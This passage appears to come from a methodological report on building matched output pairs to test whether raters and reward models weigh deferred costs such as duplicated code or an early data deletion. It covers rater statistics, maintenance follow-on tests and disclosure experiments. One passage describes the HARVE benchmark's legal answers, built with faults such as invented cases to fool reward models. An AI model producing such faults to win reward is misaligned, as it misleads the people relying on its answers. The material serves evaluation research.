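The judgments also have to be independent, and they rarely are. One rater usually judges several pairs, and several raters judge each pair. If groups of m judgments share a rater or a pair and correlate by ρ, the number required grows by a factor of

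1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45 and the total rises to about 1,240. With 30 judgments per pair and the same correlation, it rises to about 2,100. If both raters and pairs repeat, the total is higher still. Using many pairs with a few judgments each is usually better than collecting hundreds of judgments on a few pairs.

In the advice study, the 95 percent interval for immediate preference was 45.8 to 53.3, which lies entirely within 5 points of 50. The researchers still warn, rightly, that near-parity doesn't establish equivalence. They hadn't set a margin in advance, and their interval doesn't account for several people judging the same situations.

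Careless raters can also make two versions seem equally good when they aren't. In that experiment, the ranking screens initially listed the replies in the order they had been displayed, and 17 of the 159 participants left that order unchanged all eight times. If the order is random, such answers split evenly whatever the replies contain. The builder should therefore mix in a few pairs in which one version has an obvious present-day defect, such as a program that prints the wrong total. If raters don't reject the defective versions, a tie on the other pairs is weak evidence that those versions look equally good.

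#### When the average hides bad pairs

A set can pass even if some of its pairs are badly matched, as long as their differences cancel out in the average. If each pair gets nine judgments, about 4 percent of perfectly matched pairs will split 8–1 or 9–0 by chance. Such a split therefore doesn't prove that a pair is bad, but the builder can send the pair to an expert to check. If the builder drops all the lopsided pairs, the remaining pairs need new ratings from new people, because recalculating the average from the same ratings would make the set look more equal than it is.

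### Expert review

Experts review the pairs last because their time is expensive and they can find differences that ordinary raters and classifiers miss. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a review protocol that needs few changes for this purpose. The team built 784 pairs of answers on law, policy and compliance. Each pair has a sound answer and a "hacked" one containing a fault that might fool a reward model, such as an invented court case. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then inserted the fault while preserving length and structure, and three law students reviewed every pair under the attorneys' supervision.

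The reviewers applied six criteria:

1. The question is realistic.
2. The sound answer is correct.
3. The hacked answer contains the intended fault and is otherwise fluent and plausible.
4. It has no unrelated errors.
5. Both answers have about the same length, structure, tone and level of detail.
6. The hacked answer isn't obviously worse because of bad grammar or formatting.

Reviewers could accept a pair, revise it or reject it. Revisions had to be as small as possible, and revised pairs went through review again. Reviewers rejected a pair if the question was unrealistic, the sound answer was wrong, the intended fault was missing or the answers differed in uncontrolled ways.

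On average, the hacked answers had 1.01 times as many words as the sound ones. In the category where the hacked answer adds extra citations, the ratio was 1.001. But when the researchers counted tokens in a sample of 19 pairs from this category, the two answers differed by more than five tokens in every pair, probably because a legal citation has few words but many numbers and abbreviations. A reward model processes tokens, so the builder should count tokens as well as words.

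The example pair Liu and colleagues publish also shows how a second difference can get through review. A tenant facing eviction asks what defences are possible and what procedural steps to take. The sound answer tells the tenant to file a response with the court on time, attend the hearings and seek legal aid. The hacked answer adds an invented case, as intended, but leaves out all three steps. A rater could reject it for that omission without noticing the invented case. Comparing the two answers fact by fact would have revealed the omission.

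For a deferred-cost flaw, the flawed version must also cause no trouble today. The expert should first judge both versions for present use without knowing about the flaw, then learn what it is and look for anything that would make it matter sooner. For example, a company whose coding rules forbid repeated formulas would send the flawed billing program back on the first day, so the harm would no longer be deferred. The expert should also try to defend the flaw, as with the clinic's July deletion.

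If the expert finds a present-day difference that a small edit can remove, the builder revises the pair and starts again with the automatic checks, because even a one-sentence correction can change the length or contradict another part of the plan. If the difference is part of the flaw, no edit will remove it, so the builder has to drop the pair.

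## Proving that the flawed version costs more later

Once a pair has passed these tests, the two versions are equally good today, but the builder still has no evidence that the flawed one will cost more later. If it won't, raters who ignore the flaw are right, and the builder can't learn from their choices how they weigh future harm. The builder therefore has to measure the later cost, or estimate it when it can't be measured.

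### Why a label is not proof

A label such as "code smell" is a prediction that the code will be harder to change. Such labels have predictive validity if their predictions come true. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) describes predictive validity as whether measurements predict the outcomes that theory links to them. The paper notes that static analysis, which examines code without running it, would not by itself establish the long-term effects of using coding agents.

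Experts' labels can mislead too. For *Evaluating the effect of a delegated versus centralized control style*, Arisholm and Sjøberg (2004) hired 99 professional consultants for a day and recruited 59 students to modify one of two designs of a program that controls a coffee machine. In the centralised design, the front panel object stored every price and recipe and coordinated the other objects. In the delegated design, each drink object stored its own price and recipe. Experts strongly favoured the delegated design, which one designer likened to "object design at its best".

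The researchers randomly assigned people to a design within each level of experience. Everyone first did the same test task, which let the researchers adjust for skill, and then made four changes, each building on the last. Senior consultants needed less time with the delegated design. Undergraduates and junior consultants had serious trouble understanding it and did far better with the centralised one. In *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, Arisholm explains that novices trace a program step by step, which is harder when many objects share the work.

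If a builder had relied on the experts to label these two designs, the "flawed" version, which used central control, would have been easier for a junior developer to maintain. Central control might cause more trouble in a large program than in this small one, but that would also need testing.

### The follow-on test

The direct test is to request the same later changes on both versions and compare the results:

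1. List changes that the user is likely to want. Some should involve the flaw, and others should never touch it.
2. Describe and check the tasks as in the SonarSource study, so that the wording gives no hint about where to edit and a correct solution passes on both versions.
3. Give each task to the same kind of maintainer on both versions, with a fresh start for every run and no hint about which version is flawed.
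4. Compare how often the maintainers succeed, then compare time and tokens on the tasks they completed on both versions. A failed run may stop early and look cheap.

For the billing program, one follow-on task could be to raise the tax to 21 percent. A suitable control task would be to add a function that displays 1200 cents as "12.00", because it has nothing to do with tax. If the flawed version does worse on this task as well, the versions differ in some other way. The builder can subtract that difference:

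effect of the flaw = (flawed − clean, on tasks that involve the flaw) − (flawed − clean, on control tasks)

If the flawed version takes 30 percent more tokens on the tax tasks and 5 percent more on the controls, about 25 percentage points of the increase on the tax tasks are due to the flaw.

The calibration tasks in the SonarSource study, such as adding a line to the program's log at startup, are control tasks of this kind. Success rates on the controls were identical on the two sides, but the clean side had 75 percent fewer returns to files already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt traced this difference to three re-readings in a single task, so a control needs enough data to be useful.

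The main tasks also need many runs. On one of them, identical runs on the same code used between 1.4 and 10.6 million input tokens, and the study needed hundreds of runs to measure its overall saving of 7 to 8 percent. A builder needs about 200 runs on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 90 to 80 percent. The tasks must also suit the maintainer. Trivedi and Schmitt tried a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but left it out of their results because it failed too often for its token use to be informative.

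### CodeThread: one later task, two starting points

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, turned this kind of test into a general method called CodeThread. It uses existing benchmarks in which an agent has to resolve an issue in a real software project. For each issue, CodeThread creates a second starting point:

1. It deletes the contents of the functions that the task targets but keeps their names and parameters.
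2. An AI model writes a detailed description of the missing functions, and the agent under test writes them again.
3. The new code has to pass the tests of existing behaviour and fail the tests for the issue. This excludes code that is broken and code that already solves the later task.
4. The agent then tries to resolve the original issue twice, once starting from the human code and once from its own.

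The researchers tested four models on issues from four benchmarks, running each model once per issue and starting point. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent built on its own code:

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
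| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

These figures cover the 406 issues for which all four models produced a valid second starting point. Only 16 of them come from FeatBench, where a single issue shifts the score by six points, so that row means little. The largest reliable drop is GLM 4.7's 13.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.2 to 32.0 percent. The average drop across the pooled results is about 5.5 points. GPT-5 had no overall drop, because its gains and losses cancelled out. Refactoring tasks had the largest average drop, at 8.2 points, compared with 4.1 for bug fixes.

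Across all valid issues, including those that only some models shared, the two starting points led to different outcomes in 454 cases. The human code led to the better outcome in 64 percent of these, which is too lopsided to be chance. But the agent's code did better in the other 36 percent, so a single failed follow-on task is poor evidence that a particular version is worse.

#### What explained the failures

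Patel and colleagues then looked for features that distinguished cases where only the human code led to success from cases where only the agent's code did. The clearest feature of the agent's initial code was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors. For example, the human function might stop with an error when a value was missing, while the agent's function silently used a default. When the agent's code had such a change, the odds that only the human code would lead to success were 1.83 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

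This finding complicates the idea that the agent's code was harder to maintain. In a matched pair, treating a missing value differently would be a difference in current behaviour, which fuzzing might have caught. Such differences explain only some of the failures. An AI judge examined 262 cases in which only the human code led to success and the agent's code differed from it in more than style. The judge linked the failed test to the earlier difference in 20.6 percent of cases and found no such link in 74.4 percent.

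### SWE-Maintain: living with one's own changes

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SWE-Maintain, which has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode follows one project through three real changes in their original order. The agent attempts each later change from two starting points, one containing the developers' solutions to the earlier changes and the other containing the agent's own.

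This comparison is fair only if the developers' history is sound, so Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' changes and checked that every earlier test still passed at each step, except tests of behaviour the developers later changed on purpose. They also ran the first change twice from identical code. The two sets of runs differed by 1.8 points, which gives an idea of the noise.

The study tested five coding systems, each with two models, in 1,996 paired attempts. All ten system-model combinations did worse when building on their own earlier changes, by 5.6 points on average (95 percent confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The average loss grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. When the agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3 percent more tokens on their own code.

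The next step was to find out where the loss came from. The middle columns of this table count a success only if the tests of all earlier changes also pass at the end. The last column ignores those tests.

| Agent's inherited code | Attempts | Success from developers' / agent's code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% / 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
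| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% / 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% / 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes, and new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% / 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Two thirds of the later attempts started from code that was already broken in some way, and the agents almost never repaired it. They could not see the hidden tests, so they may not have known it was broken. There was no detectable loss among attempts where the inherited code passed all earlier tests and the new task was not already solved (+2.7 points, 95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

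On the new task alone, the estimate is −1.1 points with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so starting from such code could still cause a small loss. Pan and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that it is as good a starting point as the developers' own code.

One of their cases shows a real deferred cost that an average can hide. An agent had to make `parse_crontab`, a Python scheduling library, work with Python 3. The developers defined a replacement for an outdated name once, for the whole module, while the agent corrected only the places the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. Later commits added code that relied on the developers' definition. When the agent had to add a small feature for weekdays, 8 of 10 tests failed on its version because the name was undefined. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the developers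 wrote those commits for code that contained the definition. But the case has the same structure as the repeated tax rule, with a local fix in place of a shared one.

### How far the two results conflict

The two average losses are almost the same, but they measure different things:

| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent writes first | Replacements for deleted functions | One or two real changes |
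| Condition on the starting code | Must pass existing tests | None in the main result |
| Relation to the later task | The task targets the rewritten functions | 55 of 200 later tasks are independent of the earlier ones |
| Size of the later change in the benchmark | 3.25 files on average | One file (median, excluding tests) |
| Average difference in success | −5.5 points | −5.6 points |

CodeThread excludes visibly broken starting code, which causes most of the loss in SWE-Maintain. Its 5.5-point drop therefore corresponds to the last row of the previous table, where Pan and colleagues found either a small gain or a loss of about one point, depending on the measure. In both studies, agents often do worse on their own code, but the results conflict on whether this remains true once that code passes its tests.

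Several differences in design could explain this. In CodeThread, an agent has to work directly on the functions it wrote, whereas many SWE-Maintain tasks barely involve the earlier changes and so resemble control tasks. CodeThread's tasks are also larger, so poor structure has more chances to cause problems. The SWE-Maintain attempts that start from sound code are easier than the rest, since the success rate from the developers' code is 54.3 percent for these and 23.7 percent for the others. The two studies' tests may also have missed different hidden faults. Neither study can separate these explanations.

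Both studies compare authors, so the two starting points in each differ in many ways, as do pairs written independently from one specification. Neither result shows how much extra work a repeated rule or a hidden dependency causes later. A builder can use their methods on pairs that differ in a single flaw, but the main follow-on tasks should involve that flaw.

### When people do the later work

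Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran a similar test with human maintainers. First, some developers used AI assistants to add a feature to a Java web application that finds recipes, while others added it without them. The researchers then randomly assigned new developers to extend one of these solutions without AI. Altogether, 151 people, nearly all of them professionals, completed a task, 75 of them in the second phase.

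The median completion time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and the confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the code written with AI. The researchers had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. With 75, they had a 57 percent chance of detecting one.

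The times were also imprecise. Nearly half the participants took breaks, and the researchers had to replace many recorded times with participants' own estimates. Of the 225 people invited to do the second task, 150 never submitted a working solution. If difficult code made some of them give up, the completion times would not show it. A builder who uses human maintainers should therefore report how many finish each version.

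The study doesn't establish that the two kinds of code were equally easy to extend. The data also date from late 2024, before coding agents became common, so the people who wrote the AI-assisted code mostly used completion tools and chatbots. The study's design is still the best model for testing a pair with people, because those in the second group were new to the code and were randomly assigned a version.

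### Pairs labelled by an analyser

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain also tested whether static measures predict later problems. Patel and colleagues used two measures of complexity and two of code volume. None of the differences between the human and agent starting code predicted which one would succeed. The odds ratios were between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no relation. The number of lines added in the follow-on change did predict failure, but that number isn't known at handover.

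Pan and colleagues examined six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including size, complexity and how many other parts of the program they affected. None predicted when sound agent code would lead to a failure that the developers' code avoided. But simpler agent code was more likely to lead to success where the developers' code led to failure.

These findings don't prove that static measures are useless, because the confidence intervals are wide and SWE-Maintain had only 36 of the relevant failures. Larger differences in quality might predict more. Borg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which a commercial score called CodeHealth correlated with maintenance costs and the risk of defects. The lead author works for CodeScene, the company behind the score.

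An analyser is good for finding candidate matched pairs, but it can't confirm a later cost. Suppose the flawed version of a pair has 800 more warnings than the clean one, and raters have no preference between them. The raters may be ignoring later costs, or they may have correctly judged that the warnings don't matter. Until a follow-on test rules out the second explanation, the builder can only say that raters didn't care about the warnings.

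Testing a sample of pairs for each type of warning takes far fewer runs than testing every pair hundreds of times. The builder can keep the types that show a high deferred cost, but should then estimate that cost from fresh runs, because some of those types will have measured high the first time only by chance.

### The expected cost of a repeated tax rule

A follow-on test measures how much extra work a flaw causes when somebody requests a particular change. The total also depends on how likely each change is:

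expected extra cost = sum over follow-on tasks of [probability × (cost on the flawed version − cost on the clean version)]

If a task may happen more than once, its expected number of occurrences takes the place of the probability.

Suppose that the shop's full billing program repeats the tax formula in the same way as the short module, and that a junior developer will maintain it for two years. In follow-on tests, a change to the formula takes four hours longer on the flawed version. Developers also leave a wrong calculation behind in 20 percent of attempts on that version and 2 percent on the clean one. Correcting the resulting invoices takes 20 hours, so the extra errors cost 18 percent of 20 hours, or 3.6 hours. With these invented figures, the calculation is:

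| Follow-on task | Probability | Extra work | Extra errors | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tax rate changes | 25% | 4 hours | 3.6 hours | 1.90 hours |
| The rounding rule changes | 5% | 4 hours | 3.6 hours | 0.38 hours |
| Repairs get a lower tax rate | 10% | −0.5 hours | 0 | −0.05 hours |
| Invoices get a new layout | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **2.23 hours** |

The third task is easier on the flawed version, where the developer only has to edit the formula for repairs. On the clean version, the developer has to change the shared function to handle two rates. A builder who tests only tasks that the flaw makes harder will overstate how much work it adds.

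The fourth task is a control. It adds nothing to the total but matters for interpreting success rates. If someone draws follow-on tasks at random from the program's likely future, most will resemble this one, and the average difference between the versions will be close to zero. That average would be correct for the typical task but wouldn't show the extra work a tax change requires in the flawed version.

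Follow-on tests can't supply the probabilities. If the tax rate has a 5 percent chance of changing instead of 25 percent, the total falls from 2.23 hours to 0.71. The builder should take the probabilities from records, such as how often the government has changed the rate.

### Checking a latent risk in a plan

A follow-on test isn't possible for the clinic's two plans, so the builder has to combine indirect evidence:

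| Evidence | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario simulation | The events that make the two plans end differently | The outcome depends on the simulator's assumptions |
| Expert estimates | Probabilities and costs where no records exist | Experts may share a mistaken belief |
| Records of past failures | How often the event happens and what it costs | There may be few cases, from organisations that differ from this one |

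In a **scenario simulation**, a person or an AI model works through both plans under the same list of events. The simulator should see only the request, the plans and the event, since a description of the flaw would suggest the expected answer. The list should include an event unrelated to the flaw, such as a receptionist leaving in August. If that event leads to different outcomes for the two plans, the simulation is unreliable or the plans contain another difference.

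A simulation can also reveal costs that the builder overlooked. Suppose the new records system fails in October. Under the clean plan, the clinic still has the June archive on its own server, but under the flawed plan it has deleted the archive and kept only the April test copy, which is inside the failed system. This is a second possible cost of the early deletion, besides the audit, and the builder's record doesn't mention it.

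For **expert estimates**, several people who know the field should separately estimate the probability and cost of every event under both plans, without learning which plan the builder considers flawed. The spread of their answers matters as much as the average. If half of them expect no extra cost from the July deletion, the flaw is too disputed to use. But even full agreement would not prove that the flawed plan costs more, as the coffee-machine experiment showed.

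Records are the best source for probabilities. If auditors asked for the access log at 12 of 20 similar clinics, the estimated probability is 60 percent, not the 90 percent in the builder's record, and the expected cost of the audit falls from $11,160 to $7,440. With only 20 clinics, the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability runs from about 39 to 78 percent, which puts the expected cost between roughly $4,800 and $9,700. Records can also be misleading if clinics that lost their logs didn't report the loss.

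Builders can use records to estimate the probability of harm, simulation to check how the harm comes about, and experts to supply any remaining figures. The resulting estimate is weaker evidence than a follow-on test on code, so builders should report a range and drop the pair if the low end is close to zero.

### Labels with a date and a maintainer

A possible objection is that AI agents will soon make most technical debt harmless. A good agent can search a program for every copy of a tax formula in seconds. Suppose such an agent needs only 0.1 extra hours to change the formula in the flawed version and is one percentage point more likely to leave an error. Each change then adds 0.1 hours of work and an expected 0.2 hours from errors, or 0.3 hours in total. The two changes that involve every copy have a combined probability of 30 percent, so the expected extra time is 0.09 hours, or about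 five minutes. A rater who expects an agent to maintain the program would be right to treat the two versions as nearly equal.

The coffee-machine experiment supports this objection, since the maintainer's skill determined which design took less effort to maintain. CodeThread offers less support. GPT-5 had the lowest overall success rate when building on human code, but its rate didn't drop when it built on its own code, while the rates of the three more successful models dropped 6 to 10 points. Because each model built on its own code, the differences could come from how the models write code as much as from how they maintain it. Giving the same matched pair to several maintainers would separate the two.

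A more skilled agent also can't remove every deferred cost. No agent can restore an access log that the clinic has deleted, or find a copied rule in a file it can't open. Greater skill is most likely to reduce the work of fixing flaws that a maintainer can repair by reading the code.

The builder should therefore record the date and the type of maintainer with each cost, for example "2.2 hours over two years for a junior developer without AI, measured in December 2026". When much better maintainers become available, the builder can keep the pair but has to repeat the follow-on test. The request that raters see should also specify the type of maintainer, for the same reason that it specifies how long the work will be used.

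## What a rater's choice between the two versions shows

Suppose that raters compare a large set of pairs that passed all these tests, and that 62 percent of their choices go to the clean version. The flaw has moved some choices, but 38 percent still went to an output that will cost more later. A rater can fail to prefer the clean version for three reasons:

- The rater didn't notice the flaw.
- The rater noticed it but didn't foresee its cost, for example by seeing the tax formula four times without thinking of a change in the tax.
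- The rater foresaw the cost but gave it little weight, perhaps because it is far off or because somebody else will pay.

How to help a rater who chose the flawed version depends on the reason for the choice. A checklist could help raters who overlook the flaw, and a description of its consequences could help those who don't foresee them, but neither would change the mind of someone who doesn't care.

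### A model of noticing and weighing

Let n be the chance that a rater notices the flaw, and s the chance that a rater who has noticed it chooses the clean version. Raters who notice nothing see two equally good outputs and split evenly between them, as long as each version comes first equally often. The share of choices for the clean version is then

P(clean) = n·s + (1 − n)/2

Researchers who test whether people can tell two products apart use a similar formula. R Documentation's *discrim {sensR}* gives the chance of a correct answer as pd + pg(1 − pd), where pd is the proportion of people who can tell the difference and pg is the chance of guessing right. If pg is one half, this is the model above with s equal to 1. The model includes s because a rater can see the flaw and still choose the flawed version.

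A single percentage can't determine two unknowns. These two invented groups of raters give the same result until somebody tells them about the flaw:

| | Chance of noticing (n) | Chance of choosing clean once noticed (s) | Not told of the flaw | Told of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 62% | 90% |
| Group 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 62% | 70% |

For the first group, the calculation is 0.27 + 0.35, and for the second it is 0.42 + 0.20. In the blind condition, raters receive only the request and the two versions. In the disclosed condition, they also learn what the flaw is and what it will cost. Everyone then knows about the flaw, so n is 1 and the share of clean choices equals s. With both results, the researcher can calculate

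n = (blind share − 1/2) / (disclosed share − 1/2)

The estimate of n is less precise than either share. With 1,000 independent choices in each condition, the 95 percent confidence interval for n is about 0.22 to 0.38 in the first group and 0.43 to 0.77 in the second. If the disclosed share is close to 50 percent, the formula divides by almost zero and cannot be used to estimate noticing.

Full disclosure addresses the first two reasons together because it reveals both the flaw and its consequence. To separate them, the researcher can add a condition that points out the repeated formula without mentioning any consequence. Suppose 62 percent choose the clean version when blind, 74 percent when they know about the repetition, and 90 percent when they also know how it would complicate a tax change. The chance of noticing the repetition is then 12/24, or 50 percent. By the same logic, the chance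 that someone who knows about the repetition foresees its consequence is 24/40, or 60 percent. This assumes that people who foresee no consequence are indifferent to the repetition, although some may like having the formula in view.

The calculation also assumes that people who notice the flaw unaided care about it as much as people who need to be told. Experienced maintainers may well be more likely both to notice it and to care about it. Suppose that 30 percent of raters notice the flaw and 90 percent of them choose the clean version, but only 60 percent of the others would choose it after disclosure. The clean version is still chosen by 62 percent of blind raters, and by 69 percent after disclosure, so the formula gives a 63 percent chance of noticing, more than twice the true figure. Researchers can check for this by asking blind raters what differences they saw after they have chosen,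 and analysing experienced and inexperienced raters separately.

### Moving the cost to the present, and removing it

Two further conditions help to interpret the disclosed result:

| Condition | What the rater sees | What the share of clean choices measures |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | The request and the two versions | Preference in an ordinary comparison |
| Disclosed | The same, with a description of the flaw and its later cost | The weight of a known future cost |
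| Present cost | The same as disclosed, but the cost arises now | The weight of that cost without the delay |
| Null pair | Two versions without a flaw | Noise, surface cues and off-target changes |

For the billing program, the present-cost condition requires no new code, because only the date of the tax rate increase in the request has to change, from two years away to tomorrow. If 70 percent of raters choose the clean version when the increase is two years away and 90 percent when it is tomorrow, the delay has reduced the weight they give to the four hours of work caused by the flaw. If the share is 70 percent both times, delay doesn't explain why the other raters didn't choose the clean version, and some of them may regard four hours of work as minor.

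The two versions must match in the size of the cost, its probability and who bears it. Comparing a tax change that is certain to happen tomorrow with a 25 percent chance of one within two years would mix the effects of delay and uncertainty. The researcher can't always move the cost all the way to the present. Under the clinic's plan, for example, the access log is deleted on 31 July, so the researcher can move the audit from November to August but no earlier.

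Null pairs should produce an even split in the blind condition and also when the difference is disclosed. For example, if the user will run a script once and throw it away, the researcher can truthfully describe the repeated formula in the same words as before, and raters should be indifferent. If 60 percent still choose the version without the repetition, they are responding to something other than later problems, such as a general belief that repetition is bad.

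Research on misinformation suggests that a warning need not make people suspicious of everything. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 749 people judged true and false claims, most of them after a briefing. The true claims worked like null pairs, since a good briefing shouldn't reduce belief in them. Equivalence tests found no shift in that belief as large as the study's margin of 0.3 standard deviations. For unfamiliar true claims, the data were too imprecise to show equivalence. Most deferred-cost flaws will also be new to the rater, so researchers shouldn't assume that disclosure is harmless.

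Each rater should take part in only one condition. A rater who has just read about a repeated formula will look for repetition in the next pair, so that judgment is no longer blind.

### Does disclosure tell raters what to answer?

A rater who reads that one version "has a flaw that will cost four hours" can guess which answer the researcher hopes for and may give it to be helpful. This experimenter demand effect would distort both parts of the model. In the second invented group, if it added five points to the share of clean choices after disclosure, s would rise from 0.70 to 0.75 and the estimate of n would fall from 0.60 to 0.48.

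The best-known test found little sign of demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents. They told randomly chosen respondents the purpose of the experiment, sometimes by stating the hypothesis outright. On average this didn't change the results, even when the researchers offered money for answers that fitted the hypothesis, although the payments had an effect in some cases.

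The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses Sood's less comforting explanation, that online participants may not have read closely enough to know what the researchers wanted. Inattentive raters would be a problem for disclosure too, because they would miss the description of the flaw. To check for this, a researcher can ask everyone in the disclosed condition what the description said and report how many answered correctly.

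Mummolo and Peterson point out that participants in a survey experiment usually see only one of the versions being compared, which makes it hard to work out which answer would confirm the hypothesis. A rater who sees both versions and has been told about the flaw knows which choice would confirm it, so Mummolo and Peterson's result is only weak evidence that disclosure is safe here.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) measured the size of this problem by deliberately inducing demand in 11 standard tasks. The bounds they found averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they consider modest. For a choice between two equally likely options, however, 0.13 standard deviations is 6.5 percentage points, more than half of the 12-point preference in the blind condition above.

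Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, asked whether an ill-intentioned researcher could use experimenter demand to manufacture a result. They pushed participants in opposite directions on the two sides of a comparison. Even strong pressure didn't remove or reverse a real effect, but they also found false positives in larger online samples when the true effect was zero. Demand is therefore unlikely to hide a strong preference for the clean version, but it could create a small preference in a null pair.

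In their 2026 review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects and that bounding works well where doubts remain. For matched pairs, good design starts with neutral wording. The description can avoid the word "flaw" and give the facts for both versions: "Version A defines the tax formula once. Version B contains it four times. If the tax rate changes, a developer has to edit every copy." The description should also mention any real advantage of the flawed version, such as easier editing if repairs get their own tax rate.

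Researchers can bound the remaining effect by telling one group that the study expects people to choose version A and another group that it expects them to choose version B. If 73 percent of the first group and 66 percent of the second choose the clean version, and the blind share is 62 percent, then n is between 0.52 and 0.75. These groups should be separate from the main sample. Researchers should run the same check on AI raters, because the experiments above tested people, and a model trained to follow instructions may respond more strongly to a hint.

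### What a visible flaw suggests about its author

A programmer who sees the same formula four times may conclude that the author was careless and that the program probably has other faults. Although the two versions are equally good today, this rater expects the clean one to make fewer errors in this month's invoices and chooses it for that reason, without thinking about the tax rate.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give this problem a precise form. Their main example is an experiment in which people read about a country developing nuclear weapons and say whether they would support attacking it. Some read that the country is a democracy and others that it isn't. Readers who see the word "democracy" also become more likely to imagine a country in Europe, so a difference in support for an attack could come from the imagined location. The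 two descriptions are information equivalent if they leave all such background beliefs the same:

B(flawed version) = B(clean version), for every rater

The flaw may also change what a rater believes about other things, such as the author's skill or the chance of a hidden bug. If it does, the measured effect may not match the effect of the flaw itself, and random assignment doesn't fix this.

Dafoe and colleagues expect such failures whenever two features go together in the real world, because people use one to infer the other. Carelessness and duplicated code plausibly go together. Dafoe and colleagues also reviewed experiments based on scenarios, and found any sign that the researchers were aware of the problem in only 14 percent of them.

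Placebo tests measure beliefs that the treatment shouldn't change. After choosing, raters of the billing program could estimate how likely each version is to print a wrong invoice this month. The program's tests and the fuzzer found no difference between the versions, so the estimates should match. If raters expect more errors from the flawed version, part of their preference is about how the program works now.

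The researchers also tried three ways of keeping background beliefs equal:

| Method | In a matched pair | What Dafoe and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people to consider the scenario in the abstract | "Judge the code, not its author." | Ineffective |
| State the background facts | "One developer wrote both. Both passed the same 5,000 tests." | Works for the stated facts and closely related ones |
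| Describe a scenario in which chance decides the feature | "A coin toss decided whether the finished program got one copy of the formula or four." | Tends to work for all background beliefs, but raises other issues |

The coin toss suits matched pairs because the builder can actually toss the coin, so raters don't have to accept a made-up story. Telling raters about the toss also reveals the difference between the versions, so it belongs in the disclosed condition. Suppose 70 percent choose the clean version after ordinary disclosure and 62 percent after learning about the coin toss. Eight of the 20 percentage points above an even split then seem to come from beliefs about the author.

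Raters should also not know which AI system wrote the outputs. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

### What developers noticed in CodePrefBench

In the 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, developers scored 59.7 percent on security, which looked close to guessing. They were told whether to judge each pair in the test set, CodePrefBench, on correctness, speed or security. The noticing model suggests a different reading of the security score, because the developers marked 73.9 percent of the security pairs as equally secure and each tie earned half a point.

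Removing the ties gives a different picture. The last column below follows from the published scores and their ranges of uncertainty:

| Criterion | Score | Tied or uncertain | Right when they marked a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| Speed | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

The developers saw a difference in only about 26% of the security pairs (n ≈ 0.26), but when they did, they chose the secure program about 87% of the time (s ≈ 0.87). They nearly always saw a difference in the speed pairs, but picked the slower program more than one time in five. They had these problems even though they spent longer on speed and security pairs, about nine minutes each, than on correctness pairs, which took 6.8 minutes.

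The result is weak evidence of how much weight developers give to security, because they were asked directly which program was more secure. Some of the ties may also have been reasonable, since the label came from an automatic analyser and not an attack.

In the same study, Liu and colleagues trained two small AI models to compare programs on a criterion stated in the prompt, then tested them without it. Accuracy on the security pairs fell from 95.2 to 82.6 percent for one model and from 91.8 to 73.9 percent for the other. Both still favoured the secure program far more often than chance when the prompt didn't mention security. But the models had always received a criterion in training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt.

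*Broken by Default* (2026) also measures prompted noticing. The researchers took 89 AI-written programs with vulnerabilities that a logic solver had proved, and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security. The models identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable, so they could often recognise a fault they had failed to avoid when writing. A figure like this needs to be read alongside the share of sound programs that the models call vulnerable, since a reviewer that called every program vulnerable would score 89 out of 89.

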